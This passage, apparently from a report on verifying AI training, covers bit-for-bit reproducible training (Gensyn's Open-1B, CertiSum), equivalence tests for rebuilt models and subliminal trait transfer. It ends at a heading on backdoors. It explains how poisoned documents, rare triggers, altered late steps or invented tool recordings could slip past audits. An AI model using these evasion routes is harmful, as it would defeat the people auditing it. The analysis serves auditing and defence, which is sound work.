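Gensyn's program splits the training text into numbered pieces and assigns them to the GPUs in turn. With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 gets pieces 5, 53, 101 and so on. A single GPU that replays the run reads all the pieces in the same order.

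The choice of kernel can vary even on one machine, because software often runs several candidates and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of Nvidia GPU for nine sizes of matrix multiplication. The search picked the same kernel on all three GPUs for only three sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine sizes, because nearly equal candidates swapped places.

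### Open-1B: a fixed order for every sum

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on about 400 billion tokens (units of text) in 80,957 steps. The run took 29.5 days on six machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. Gensyn published the weights, the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and checksums for every step. The developers of OLMo and Apertus published most of this too, but according to Donaghy and colleagues, someone who follows the OLMo or Apertus recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights.

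In a speed test of the same model, Gensyn's method took 6.8 times as long as ordinary, optimised PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times as long on six. The gap narrowed because PyTorch lost a larger share of its time to the slow network between machines, so it could be wider on a better cluster. These figures exclude the checksums, which took about six seconds per step. With checksums, Gensyn's method processed about 169,000 tokens a second on six machines, while PyTorch without them processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. At PyTorch's speed, the whole run would have taken about four days.

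Cross-hardware reproducible training with 16-bit numbers was about twelve times slower than PyTorch on one machine, so Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications, which made its model, Open-1B, worse. Open-1B finished with a training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 2.6, about 0.2 higher than a PyTorch version trained on the same data with 16-bit numbers. Gensyn also used only a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute had used for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

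### Replaying one step on one device

To check a step, an auditor doesn't need 48 GPUs. One device can do the work of all of them in turn, provided that it adds up the results in the same order as the cluster did. In the main part of the run, a step used 4,718,592 tokens in 288 batches, six for each GPU. The replay goes like this:

1. Load a published checkpoint, which contains the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them.
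2. Reconstruct the 288 batches from the published data.
3. For the first GPU's six batches, compute the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's error, and add the six results together. Do the same for each of the other GPUs.
4. Add the totals for the eight GPUs in the first machine, in order, and then those for each of the other machines.
5. Combine the six machines' totals in the same pairs as the cluster. If the totals are a to f, the order is ((a + b) + (c + d)) + (e + f).
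6. Use the result to adjust the weights, and compare the checksum of the new state with the published one.

One H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step at the speed Gensyn measured on a single machine. Memory isn't a serious obstacle either, because the weights and running averages take ten bytes per weight, or about 16 gigabytes in total.

Gensyn's audit program also runs on Apple's GPUs and on ordinary CPUs, without Nvidia's closed libraries or firmware. If a CPU produces the same checksum as 48 Nvidia GPUs, those closed components can't have changed the result of that step. This is stronger evidence than the random check on matrix products described earlier, which has to allow for small rounding differences.

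However, Donaghy and colleagues mostly describe how a replay works and provide little evidence that it does. Engineering problems forced them to restart the run from a checkpoint several times, and they confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same checksums. Their cluster could therefore repeat its own work. But Gensyn's audit depends on replaying the run on a different number of devices, and Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum* that Gensyn reports no such replay. Anyone with a suitable GPU could now try one, since the checkpoints and checksums are public.

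### How many steps people would have to check

Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps, because few people could repeat the whole run. The usefulness of a partial audit depends on how many steps someone has altered. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random:

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 ÷ 80,957, or about 1.2% |
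| 10 | 1 − (1 − 0.01235)¹⁰, or about 12% |
| 100 | 1 − (1 − 0.01235)¹⁰⁰, or about 71% |

These odds are poor against a careful attacker. Donaghy and colleagues cite research suggesting that a backdoor may need only a few poisoned examples, and each step in the main part of the run contains 1,152 sequences of text. It isn't clear that a backdoor added in one step would survive tens of thousands of later steps, but an attacker could choose one of the last steps. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, auditors would have to check 95% of the steps.

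Checking random steps is inconvenient because an auditor who picks a step halfway between two checkpoints presumably has to replay about 50 steps to reach it. Checking ten complete stretches of 100 steps would be more efficient. But if an attacker had put ten altered steps into the same stretch, the chance of finding them would fall from 12% back to 1.2%.

A complete audit would take a lot of computing, but it is feasible. Running all the steps would take one H100 about 880 days, or 1,000 of them less than a day. The volunteers would have to divide up the steps in advance. If they made 80,957 checks but chose each step at random, they would miss about 37% of the run. Users who didn't take part would also have to trust the volunteers' reports, as they do with Debian's rebuilders.

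Donaghy and colleagues write that the run ends in a single hash which "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared. A dishonest developer could publish a hash too, so the proof depends on a complete set of replays reaching the result that the hash identifies. Those replays would show only that the declared data and code produced the weights, not that the data was harmless.

### Can auditors read the arithmetic library?

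Everyone who replays a step needs RepOps, the Gensyn library that carries out the arithmetic. Auditors can't assume they will be able to inspect its source code. Donaghy and colleagues say they provide RepOps, but they also call it proprietary and don't specify whether auditors get source code or a binary. Gensyn also documents a related product called REE, which runs finished models and includes the RepOps routines. The scripts in REE's public repository are open source, but REE as a whole is not, and it downloads proprietary components from Gensyn's servers.

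If it isn't, RepOps is a binary seed for the audit, and auditors are in the same position as rebuilders who all install the same `gcc` binary. Suppose RepOps changed the weights slightly whenever it processed a certain document. The same change would happen on the cluster and on every auditor's machine, so all the checksums would match.

The best remedy would be a second library written by someone else, as in diverse double-compiling. Unlike two correct compilers, two correct libraries would have to produce the same bits, because the rules for order and rounding determine every result. Donaghy and colleagues explain many of these rules, but an independent programmer would need all of them, including how RepOps orders the sums inside each operation.

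Auditors also have to keep the right version of REE. Gensyn warns that version 0.6.0 changed the exact output of one operation, so current versions may fail to reproduce some results recorded with version 0.5.0.

### CertiSum: sums that don't round

The computer doesn't need to add numbers in a fixed order if it never rounds during the sum. Whole numbers can be added without rounding, as long as no total becomes too large to store. For example, 3, 5 and −8 add up to 0 in any order. Open-1B already benefits from this because it adds up many of its 8-bit products as 32-bit whole numbers.

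CertiSum applies the idea to an even smaller number format, MXFP4. Each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. If the scales are all the same, every product is a whole number of quarters, and the largest, 6 × 6, is 144 quarters. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so a sum in that format can include more than 116,000 of the largest products without rounding.

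If blocks have very different scales, the totals may no longer fit. Rhyner and colleagues' program therefore checks each result, using a bound that is quick to compute. Suppose one row, in whole units, is (1, −3, 2) and the other is (4, 0, −5). Ignoring signs, the first row adds up to 6 and the largest number in the second is 5, so no partial sum of the products can exceed 6 × 5 = 30, whatever the order. If this bound is below 16,777,216, the GPU's ordinary result is exact and the program can keep it. The program computes the row totals while it converts the numbers to four bits, so checking a result takes the same time however many terms it has.

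When the bound is too high, CertiSum computes tighter ones, and if those are also too high, it recomputes the result exactly. In a test on web text, at least 99.2% of matrix multiplication results would have been exact regardless of the order of the additions. For some operations, including attention (the part of a model that relates the tokens in a text to each other), the check succeeds so rarely that CertiSum skips it and uses slower, exact routines.

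Several GPUs working on one sum must also avoid rounding their own totals before combining them. If one GPU's total is 16,777,217 and another's is −16,777,216, the answer is 1. But the 32-bit format would round the first total to 16,777,216, and the answer would become 0. CertiSum combines the exact totals, then rounds once.

Exact sums are particularly useful for comparing results from different manufacturers' chips. At this low precision, AMD's and Nvidia's chips round intermediate results differently, so their sums may not match even if they add in the same order.

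Rhyner and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. The two runs had identical losses at every step and identical final weights. With the manufacturers' standard routines, the losses differed from the first step onward. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. In another test, on AMD GPUs only, the researchers changed the number of GPUs and the division of work between them every 40 steps. CertiSum's results were identical to those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU, while an inexact version diverged immediately after the first change.

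CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5% longer per step than this inexact version for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. The researchers timed it only on AMD GPUs, with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights. Open-1B's slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times is relative to ordinary 16-bit training. CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training for larger inputs, because four-bit arithmetic is fast.

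This makes exact sums look like the better approach for new GPUs, but Rhyner and colleagues have tested it on far less training. In the comparison between manufacturers, each run used about 820,000 tokens, roughly one for every 490,000 in Open-1B's run. CertiSum also depends on each chip keeping enough digits when it adds several products at once. Manufacturers don't promise this, so someone has to test every new design. The method also relies on the very small numbers in the format, and Rhyner and colleagues expect the low-compute check to succeed less often even with 8-bit numbers.

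The researchers disclose that they used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help implement CertiSum and optimise its GPU routines, and that they reviewed the code it generated. AI systems are therefore already helping to write software that people may use to audit AI training.

### Batch-invariant kernels for running models

Most work on this problem concerns inference, which means running a finished model. A company usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how a GPU divides up its sums, so the same question can get a different answer depending on how busy the service is.

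Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Reproducibility* by repeatedly processing each question alongside different sets of other questions. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens shifted noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. Answers are therefore most likely to diverge at points where no next token has a probability close to 1.

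Batch-invariant kernels, which the company Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, prevent this by having one processing unit compute each sum from start to finish, so other requests in the batch don't affect the order of addition. But the order still changes when a model is spread over a different number of GPUs, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. If two GPUs share a sum of eight terms, each adds four terms in sequence and they then combine the two totals, whereas four GPUs each add two terms and then combine four totals. Zhang and colleagues' method always adds the terms in pairs, then adds the resulting totals in pairs, so the order is the same for one, two, four or eight GPUs.

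Neither method guarantees the same bits on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues got identical results for the main matrix multiplications across three generations of Nvidia GPU. They fixed the choice of kernel and the order of the sums, and avoided the chips' specialised matrix units, whose rounding Nvidia doesn't document. They left attention and several other operations unchanged.

Cooper and colleagues also found that the standard template for one of their models put the current date into the model's input. When a test ran past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs. They set the date to a constant value, as Debian's developers do with SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.

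The overheads below for batch-invariant kernels and paired sums come from earlier work, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues. The hardware and models differed, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Use | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | Type of processor and, according to Gensyn, number of GPUs | Training | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of 16-bit PyTorch |
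| CertiSum | Manufacturer and number of GPUs | Training and inference | 11.8 to 60.5% more time than inexact four-bit training, for larger inputs |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Size of the batch | Inference | 1.6 to 2.1 times the usual time |
| Paired sums | Size of the batch and number of GPUs | Inference and reinforcement learning | 22 to 63% more time |

### What nobody has repeated yet

Training Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, some 1,600 times fewer than the larger Apertus model by the same rule of thumb. If Gensyn's slowdown stayed the same, training Apertus on 4,000 GPUs would take eight to ten months instead of a month and a half. Replaying a step on one device would also be harder, because a model with 70 billion weights needs 700 gigabytes of memory at ten bytes per weight. CertiSum might reduce the slowdown, but nobody has used it for a complete training run. Frontier models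 are larger still, and the companies that train them don't publish the data.

Gensyn's audit also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model often runs in one program to write answers and in another to be trained, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by making both programs add numbers in the same order. This makes the arithmetic easier to repeat, but an auditor must also obtain exactly the same answers and scores.

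That becomes much harder when the model uses tools. Suppose it writes a program and gets a point if the program finishes within ten seconds. The program might finish in time on the developer's machine and time out on the auditor's. If many copies of the model work at once, the order in which they finish may also determine which answers go into which training step. The developer could record both the results and the order. Gensyn's documentation says external tool results are reproducible only if the application saves the exact outputs and replays them.

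A recording lets an auditor check that the training program processed the recorded results correctly, but not that the results were real. The auditor might be unable to repeat a web search because the pages have changed, or to have answers scored again by a commercial AI model because the company has withdrawn it. A developer could therefore put invented search results or scores in the recording, and the auditor's weights would still match bit for bit. The search engine or the scoring company could sign each response so that the developer couldn't alter it, but the auditor would then have to trust those companies and still couldn't repeat the searches or scoring.

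## What counts as the same model

A rebuilder who can't repeat a training run bit for bit will get different weights even if the developer was honest. The rebuilder then has to show that the new model is close enough to the old one, which requires a definition of "close enough". The Open Source AI Definition's phrase "a substantially equivalent system" doesn't supply one.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model, and another team retrains it from the laboratory's code and data. The two models are bitwise equivalent if their weights are identical byte for byte. They are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs, or statistically indistinguishable ones, on a stated set of inputs. They are functionally equivalent if they perform the same tasks equally well, within a stated tolerance, even if individual answers differ.

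Bitwise equivalence would prove that the team's process produces exactly the published weights, including any backdoor in them. Behavioural equivalence would prove that the two models behave alike on the inputs tested, and make it likely that they do on similar inputs. Functional equivalence would prove that the team can make a model about as useful as the original. That may be enough for a team that has lost the original, but functional equivalence is weak evidence that the original came from the process the laboratory described.

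### Near matches in Java packages

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Google, Oracle and Red Hat rebuild popular Java packages from source and distribute their own copies. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2024) compared these copies with each other and with those in the main Java registry. Of 14,156 pairs of packages built by different organisations from equivalent source code, 26.5% differed in at least one compiled file.

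Many of the differences were trivial. A compiled Java file contains a numbered list of the names and values it uses, and in just over half of the differing files, the two lists had the same entries in a different order. The researchers therefore defined four levels of equivalence:

| Level | Two files are equivalent if | Pairs of packages that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their bytes are the same | 26.5% |
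| 2 | They differ only in order, or in parts that have no effect when the program runs | 19.6% |
| 3 | They use different instructions with the same meaning | 13.7 to 16.7%, depending on the tool |
| 4 | A similarity score puts them close enough together | Depends on the threshold |

For levels 2 and 3, a program converts both files into a simplified form and checks that the results are identical. This method misses some pairs of programs that behave alike, as any general method must, but it rarely accepts a pair that behaves differently.

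Level 4 is much riskier. With a loose threshold, the similarity score matched 99.2% of equivalent files from the same major version of a compiler, more than any other method. But when Dietrich and colleagues tried it on 202 pairs of files from before and after a security fix, it distinguished only 17.3% of the pairs. In the other 167, it classed the vulnerable file as equivalent to the repaired one. A stricter threshold distinguished 98.5% of these pairs but failed to match about a fifth of the equivalent files.

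Small differences can also add up under level 4. Suppose a tester accepts a rebuilt model if its score is within one point of the previous model's, and each of three rebuilds scores 0.8 points lower than the one before. All three pass, but the final model scores 2.4 points lower than the original.

Testers could try something like level 2 on weights. In a simple neural network, swapping two units in a layer, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the file but not the outputs, apart from rounding. If two training runs produced the same network in a different order, a program could sort the units before comparing them. But separate training runs usually produce models that give different answers, and reordering the units can't make those models match.

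### How far apart honest runs end up

A training program uses a random seed, a starting value for its random numbers, to choose the initial weights and often the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different model. A functional test has to accept such models, or it would reject rebuilds that nobody tampered with. Its tolerance must therefore be at least as large as the differences between these models' results.

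*The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained with a different seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied newer types of model, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size mostly got similar scores but often got different questions right.

The researchers measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, they agree by chance 25% of the time. A kappa of 0.5 is halfway from 25% to 100%, so two models would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

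Two of the ten largest models also did clearly worse than the others, after sudden jumps in their training error. A team that happened to use one of those seeds would fail a functional test even if it followed the recipe exactly.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times that of a single run. If the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of honest pairs will differ by less than 1.96 × 1.41, or about 2.8, single-run standard deviations. The last column gives the resulting tolerance.

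| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Tolerance that 95% of honest pairs would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a description continues | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, school and university subjects | 14,042 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval, writing short programs | 164 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 100 | 2.15 | 6.0 |

A tight tolerance isn't necessarily informative. These models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a match there would mean only that both models were guessing. Using more benchmarks also makes an honest rebuild more likely to fail by chance. With the 13 that Madaan and colleagues used, it would have a 49% chance of missing the tolerance on at least one if the results were independent.

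More recent work shows that the spread depends heavily on the model and the test. Three runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but differed by up to 1.6 points on a test of grammar. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed. Fine-tuning can add further variation. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the fine-tuning seed, the results varied roughly twice as much as the 3.4 points either way expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

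Fixing only some sources of randomness may not reduce the variation between training runs much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a small model's error was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. This fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that slight instability is enough to cause most of the variation. Rounding differences between GPUs could therefore make a rebuilt model differ from the original almost as much as a new seed would.

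Laboratories rarely know how much large models vary between training runs, because measuring this means repeating the whole run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run as a substitute. This requires no additional runs, but one run can be smooth even when some other seeds lead to much worse models, as happened in PolyPythias.

A functional test can miss a change to the whole collection of training data. *ReScraper* (2026) reports training a model with 400 million weights five times on each of two differently prepared collections of web text. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, so the difference is clear with five runs on each side. But suppose the published model comes from the better collection and a team rebuilds it once from the other. The test would need a tolerance of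 about 0.011 to accept honest rebuilds, and the team's model would fall outside it only about six times in ten. Such a test has little chance of detecting a few altered documents.

Scores also don't show how models differ in the probabilities they assign to words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured these differences in five of the PolyPythias runs at each size. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If one model gives two possible words a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.21 bits.

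The models became less alike early in training as they learned to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger ones later became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found that for rare words, the models were less alike after training than before it. Bigger models may therefore agree better overall, but a tester would most need them to agree on rare inputs, because an attacker would choose a rare trigger.

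A model's scores vary even when its weights stay the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for choosing words. On small sets of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points. One of these sets has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. Averaging many attempts reduces this variation, but not the spread between training runs.

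### Comparing samples of text

Benchmarks compare scores, while a behavioural test compares the outputs themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for people who use a published model through a company's servers. The company may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save money, or changed the model in some other way, without telling anyone. The test works like this:

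1. Choose some prompts. The researchers used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, for the model to continue.
2. For each prompt, collect about ten continuations from the company and ten from a trusted copy of the weights. Each can be up to 50 tokens long.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the company, for pairs from the trusted copy and for mixed pairs. Add the averages for the unmixed pairs and subtract twice the average for the mixed ones.
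5. Make the same calculation 1,000 times with two samples from the trusted copy. If the company's result is higher than 95% of these, conclude that the models differ.

If two continuations from the same source match at six positions on average, and two from different sources match at four, the result is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. For identical models, it would be close to zero.

With these sample sizes, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across cases where a model had been compressed or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial versions of Llama models, at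 less than a dollar per audit. Eleven failed, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

A later test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), needs only one continuation per prompt from the company but typically 100 from the trusted copy. The tester uses the trusted model's probabilities to rank the company's continuation among the trusted copy's. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. The company needs to supply only ordinary text, not probabilities.

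These tests suit someone who has the published weights and wants to know whether a company is running them. They are less suitable for a retrained model, because an honest rebuild with a different seed has different output probabilities and would fail given enough samples. Gao and colleagues also use their result to measure the distance between models. A tester could therefore check whether a rebuilt model is further from the original than honest rebuilds are from each other, but someone would first have to pay for several honest rebuilds.

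### What random prompts miss

Suppose a tester gives two models 10,000 random prompts and finds no difference. If the models differed on a share p of such prompts, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the models differ on at most about 3 in 10,000 such prompts.

A test on 10,000 prompts would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt in a million. The chance of meeting the trigger is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, and the tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger, since they can enter it deliberately. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences.

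This calculation also assumes that the tester would notice any difference. With a kappa of 0.5, two honestly trained models would disagree on about 3,750 of 10,000 four-option questions. Even if the tester happened to include the trigger, the attacker's answer would be hard to distinguish from the thousands of other disagreements.

Attackers can plant such a trigger through the training data. In 2025, Souly and colleagues (cited by Donaghy and colleagues) reported that this takes a small number of poisoned documents, and that the number stays roughly the same as models and their training data grow.

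If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, their share shrinks as the collection grows. Suppose 250 are enough. They would make up one in 40,000 documents in a collection of 10 million, but only one in 40 million in a collection of 10 billion. Reviewers who read 100,000 documents chosen at random from the larger collection would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones.

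A functional test of a rebuilt model would probably miss such a backdoor. If the published data includes the poisoned documents, both models will probably have it. If the developer left them out, only the original will have it, but the two models will still do about equally well on ordinary tasks.

### Tolerance in tests of GPU kernels

Programmers also rely on approximate matches when they test the GPU kernels that do a model's arithmetic. They compare a new kernel's results with those of a reference version, with a tolerance for rounding. Rhyner and colleagues, citing two papers from 2026, say such tolerances could let many incorrect kernels pass.

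Suppose a kernel is meant to add 4,096 positive numbers of about the same size, but always leaves out the last one. Its result is about 0.02% too low, so it passes a test that allows an error of 0.1%. Inputs in which the last number is much larger than the rest would expose the mistake, but the programmer has to think to try them. A mistake that appears only on one rare input pattern is as hard to find by random testing as a backdoor in a model.

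Exact sums, as in CertiSum, allow a stricter test, because programmers can reject any kernel that returns different bits. The test still covers only the inputs they try.

The table compares all these ways of checking for a match.

| Criterion | Cost | What passing shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise equivalence of weights | A complete training run with slower, repeatable arithmetic, and access to the exact data | The declared code and data produce exactly the published weights | Backdoors in the declared data or code, or in tools that both sides share |
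| Behavioural equivalence | Less than a dollar for a small audit against known weights; several training runs to judge a retrained model | Large differences are unlikely on prompts like those in the test | Rare triggers and very small changes |
| Functional equivalence | Several training runs to measure the spread between seeds, then the benchmarks | The rebuilders can make a model that does the tested tasks about as well | Backdoors, and changes to the data that move scores by less than the spread |
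| Match within a tolerance, for a GPU kernel | A reference kernel and a set of test inputs | The kernel's results are close to the reference on those inputs | Errors smaller than the tolerance, and errors on inputs that nobody tried |

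## Models built with the help of earlier models

A team that retrains a model starts from the developer's training data, and earlier models may have written, sorted or checked much of it. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes a model with 550 billion weights that learned from 20 trillion tokens of text. Some of that text came from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which turned facts from Wikipedia into quiz questions and wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Nvidia had already used a Qwen3 model to revise English Wikipedia articles for the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), developers rephrased two trillion tokens for a single collection, Nemotron-CC.

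Models also check data. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a Qwen3 model wrote multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek-V3 answered each one several times. Nvidia kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. This removes occasional mistakes but would keep any that DeepSeek-V3 made consistently.

After pretraining, Nvidia trained Ultra on transcripts of other models' work, including about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out tasks by typing commands. Nvidia then used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Ultra wrote answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of more than ten specialised teacher models.

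Models also write training software. Rhyner and colleagues used Claude Code for CertiSum, and Tang, Anand and Paulo disclose in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that AI tools helped them implement their experiments.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used the public documents of four releases to trace their dependencies on earlier models. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some the developers hadn't known about. The count is a lower limit because it includes only what developers disclosed. One Qwen3 model both wrote answers for Olmo 3 to learn from and judged Olmo's own answers during reinforcement learning. The tracing program runs on Claude Code because the documents had become too scattered for people to follow by hand.

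Some developers have to trace these chains for legal reasons. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Nvidia training dataset generated partly with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who publishes a model trained on it must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

### How far the likeness to a compiler goes

Compilers have passed the number 10 for a newline from one binary to the next, though the number doesn't appear in their current source. A model that writes training text for its successor might pass on a trait in a similar way, even if people read all the text and found nothing wrong with it.

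A correct compiler isn't supposed to leave any trace of itself in how the next compiler behaves, but developers use a teacher model because they want it to influence the next model. Two correct compilers can lead to the same final file, while two good teachers will write different texts, neither of which is the correct one.

Developers can also save the text a teacher model writes, so a rebuilder doesn't need to run the teacher again, just as someone who has bison's ready-made parser doesn't need an earlier bison. The saved text is a generated file that people treat as source. Distillation of the kind Nvidia used for Ultra is harder to repeat, because the rebuilder needs either the teachers' weights or a record of the probabilities they produced.

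Thompson's compiler also copied its backdoor in full every time. In training, the rest of the data also affects what a model learns, so a trait from its teacher may weaken, change or disappear.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

The best evidence that traits can pass through apparently meaningless data comes from an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

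1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these answers, without telling it about the animal.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

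In one case, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. It answers a number question with a + b, and b alone determines how much it likes owls. Someone makes a teacher by raising b to 1.1, so the teacher answers 2.1. A student that starts from the original weights answers 2, and training it to match the teacher raises a and b equally, to 1.05 each. Because b has risen, the student now likes owls more, although it was trained only on a number.

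Another student model outputs a − b and starts at a = 3 and b = 1, so its first output is also 2. Training it to output 2.1 raises a to 3.05 and lowers b to 0.95, which weakens this student's preference for owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real models. Telling the teacher about its favourite animal shifts its internal state in a particular direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift in the teacher, almost nothing passed to the student. The shift extracted from OLMo also made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait, which fits the original experiments, where traits failed to pass between different models.

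*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions. They compared students whose teachers favoured an animal with control students whose teachers did not. Pythia is a family of small open models. The last column covers only the students that favoured the animal more than every control did.

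| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
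| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

So the effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is usually small without them. Tang and colleagues had to retrain some of the models for this comparison because a published set of Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights actually had the same ones.

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5 to 36% did. A reviewer with a table of frequencies might therefore notice something odd about the Pythia data, though not that it concerned dogs.

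When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Nvidia trained Ultra in a similar way. However, those probabilities include probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. In a related test, in which a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, excluding those names removed almost all of the effect.

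Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to fixed weights, because the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the standard instruction at the start of the conversation. Removing that instruction cut the wolf student's rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights. A developer can't predict from these results whether the effect will occur in a given training run.

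### Passing on a backdoor

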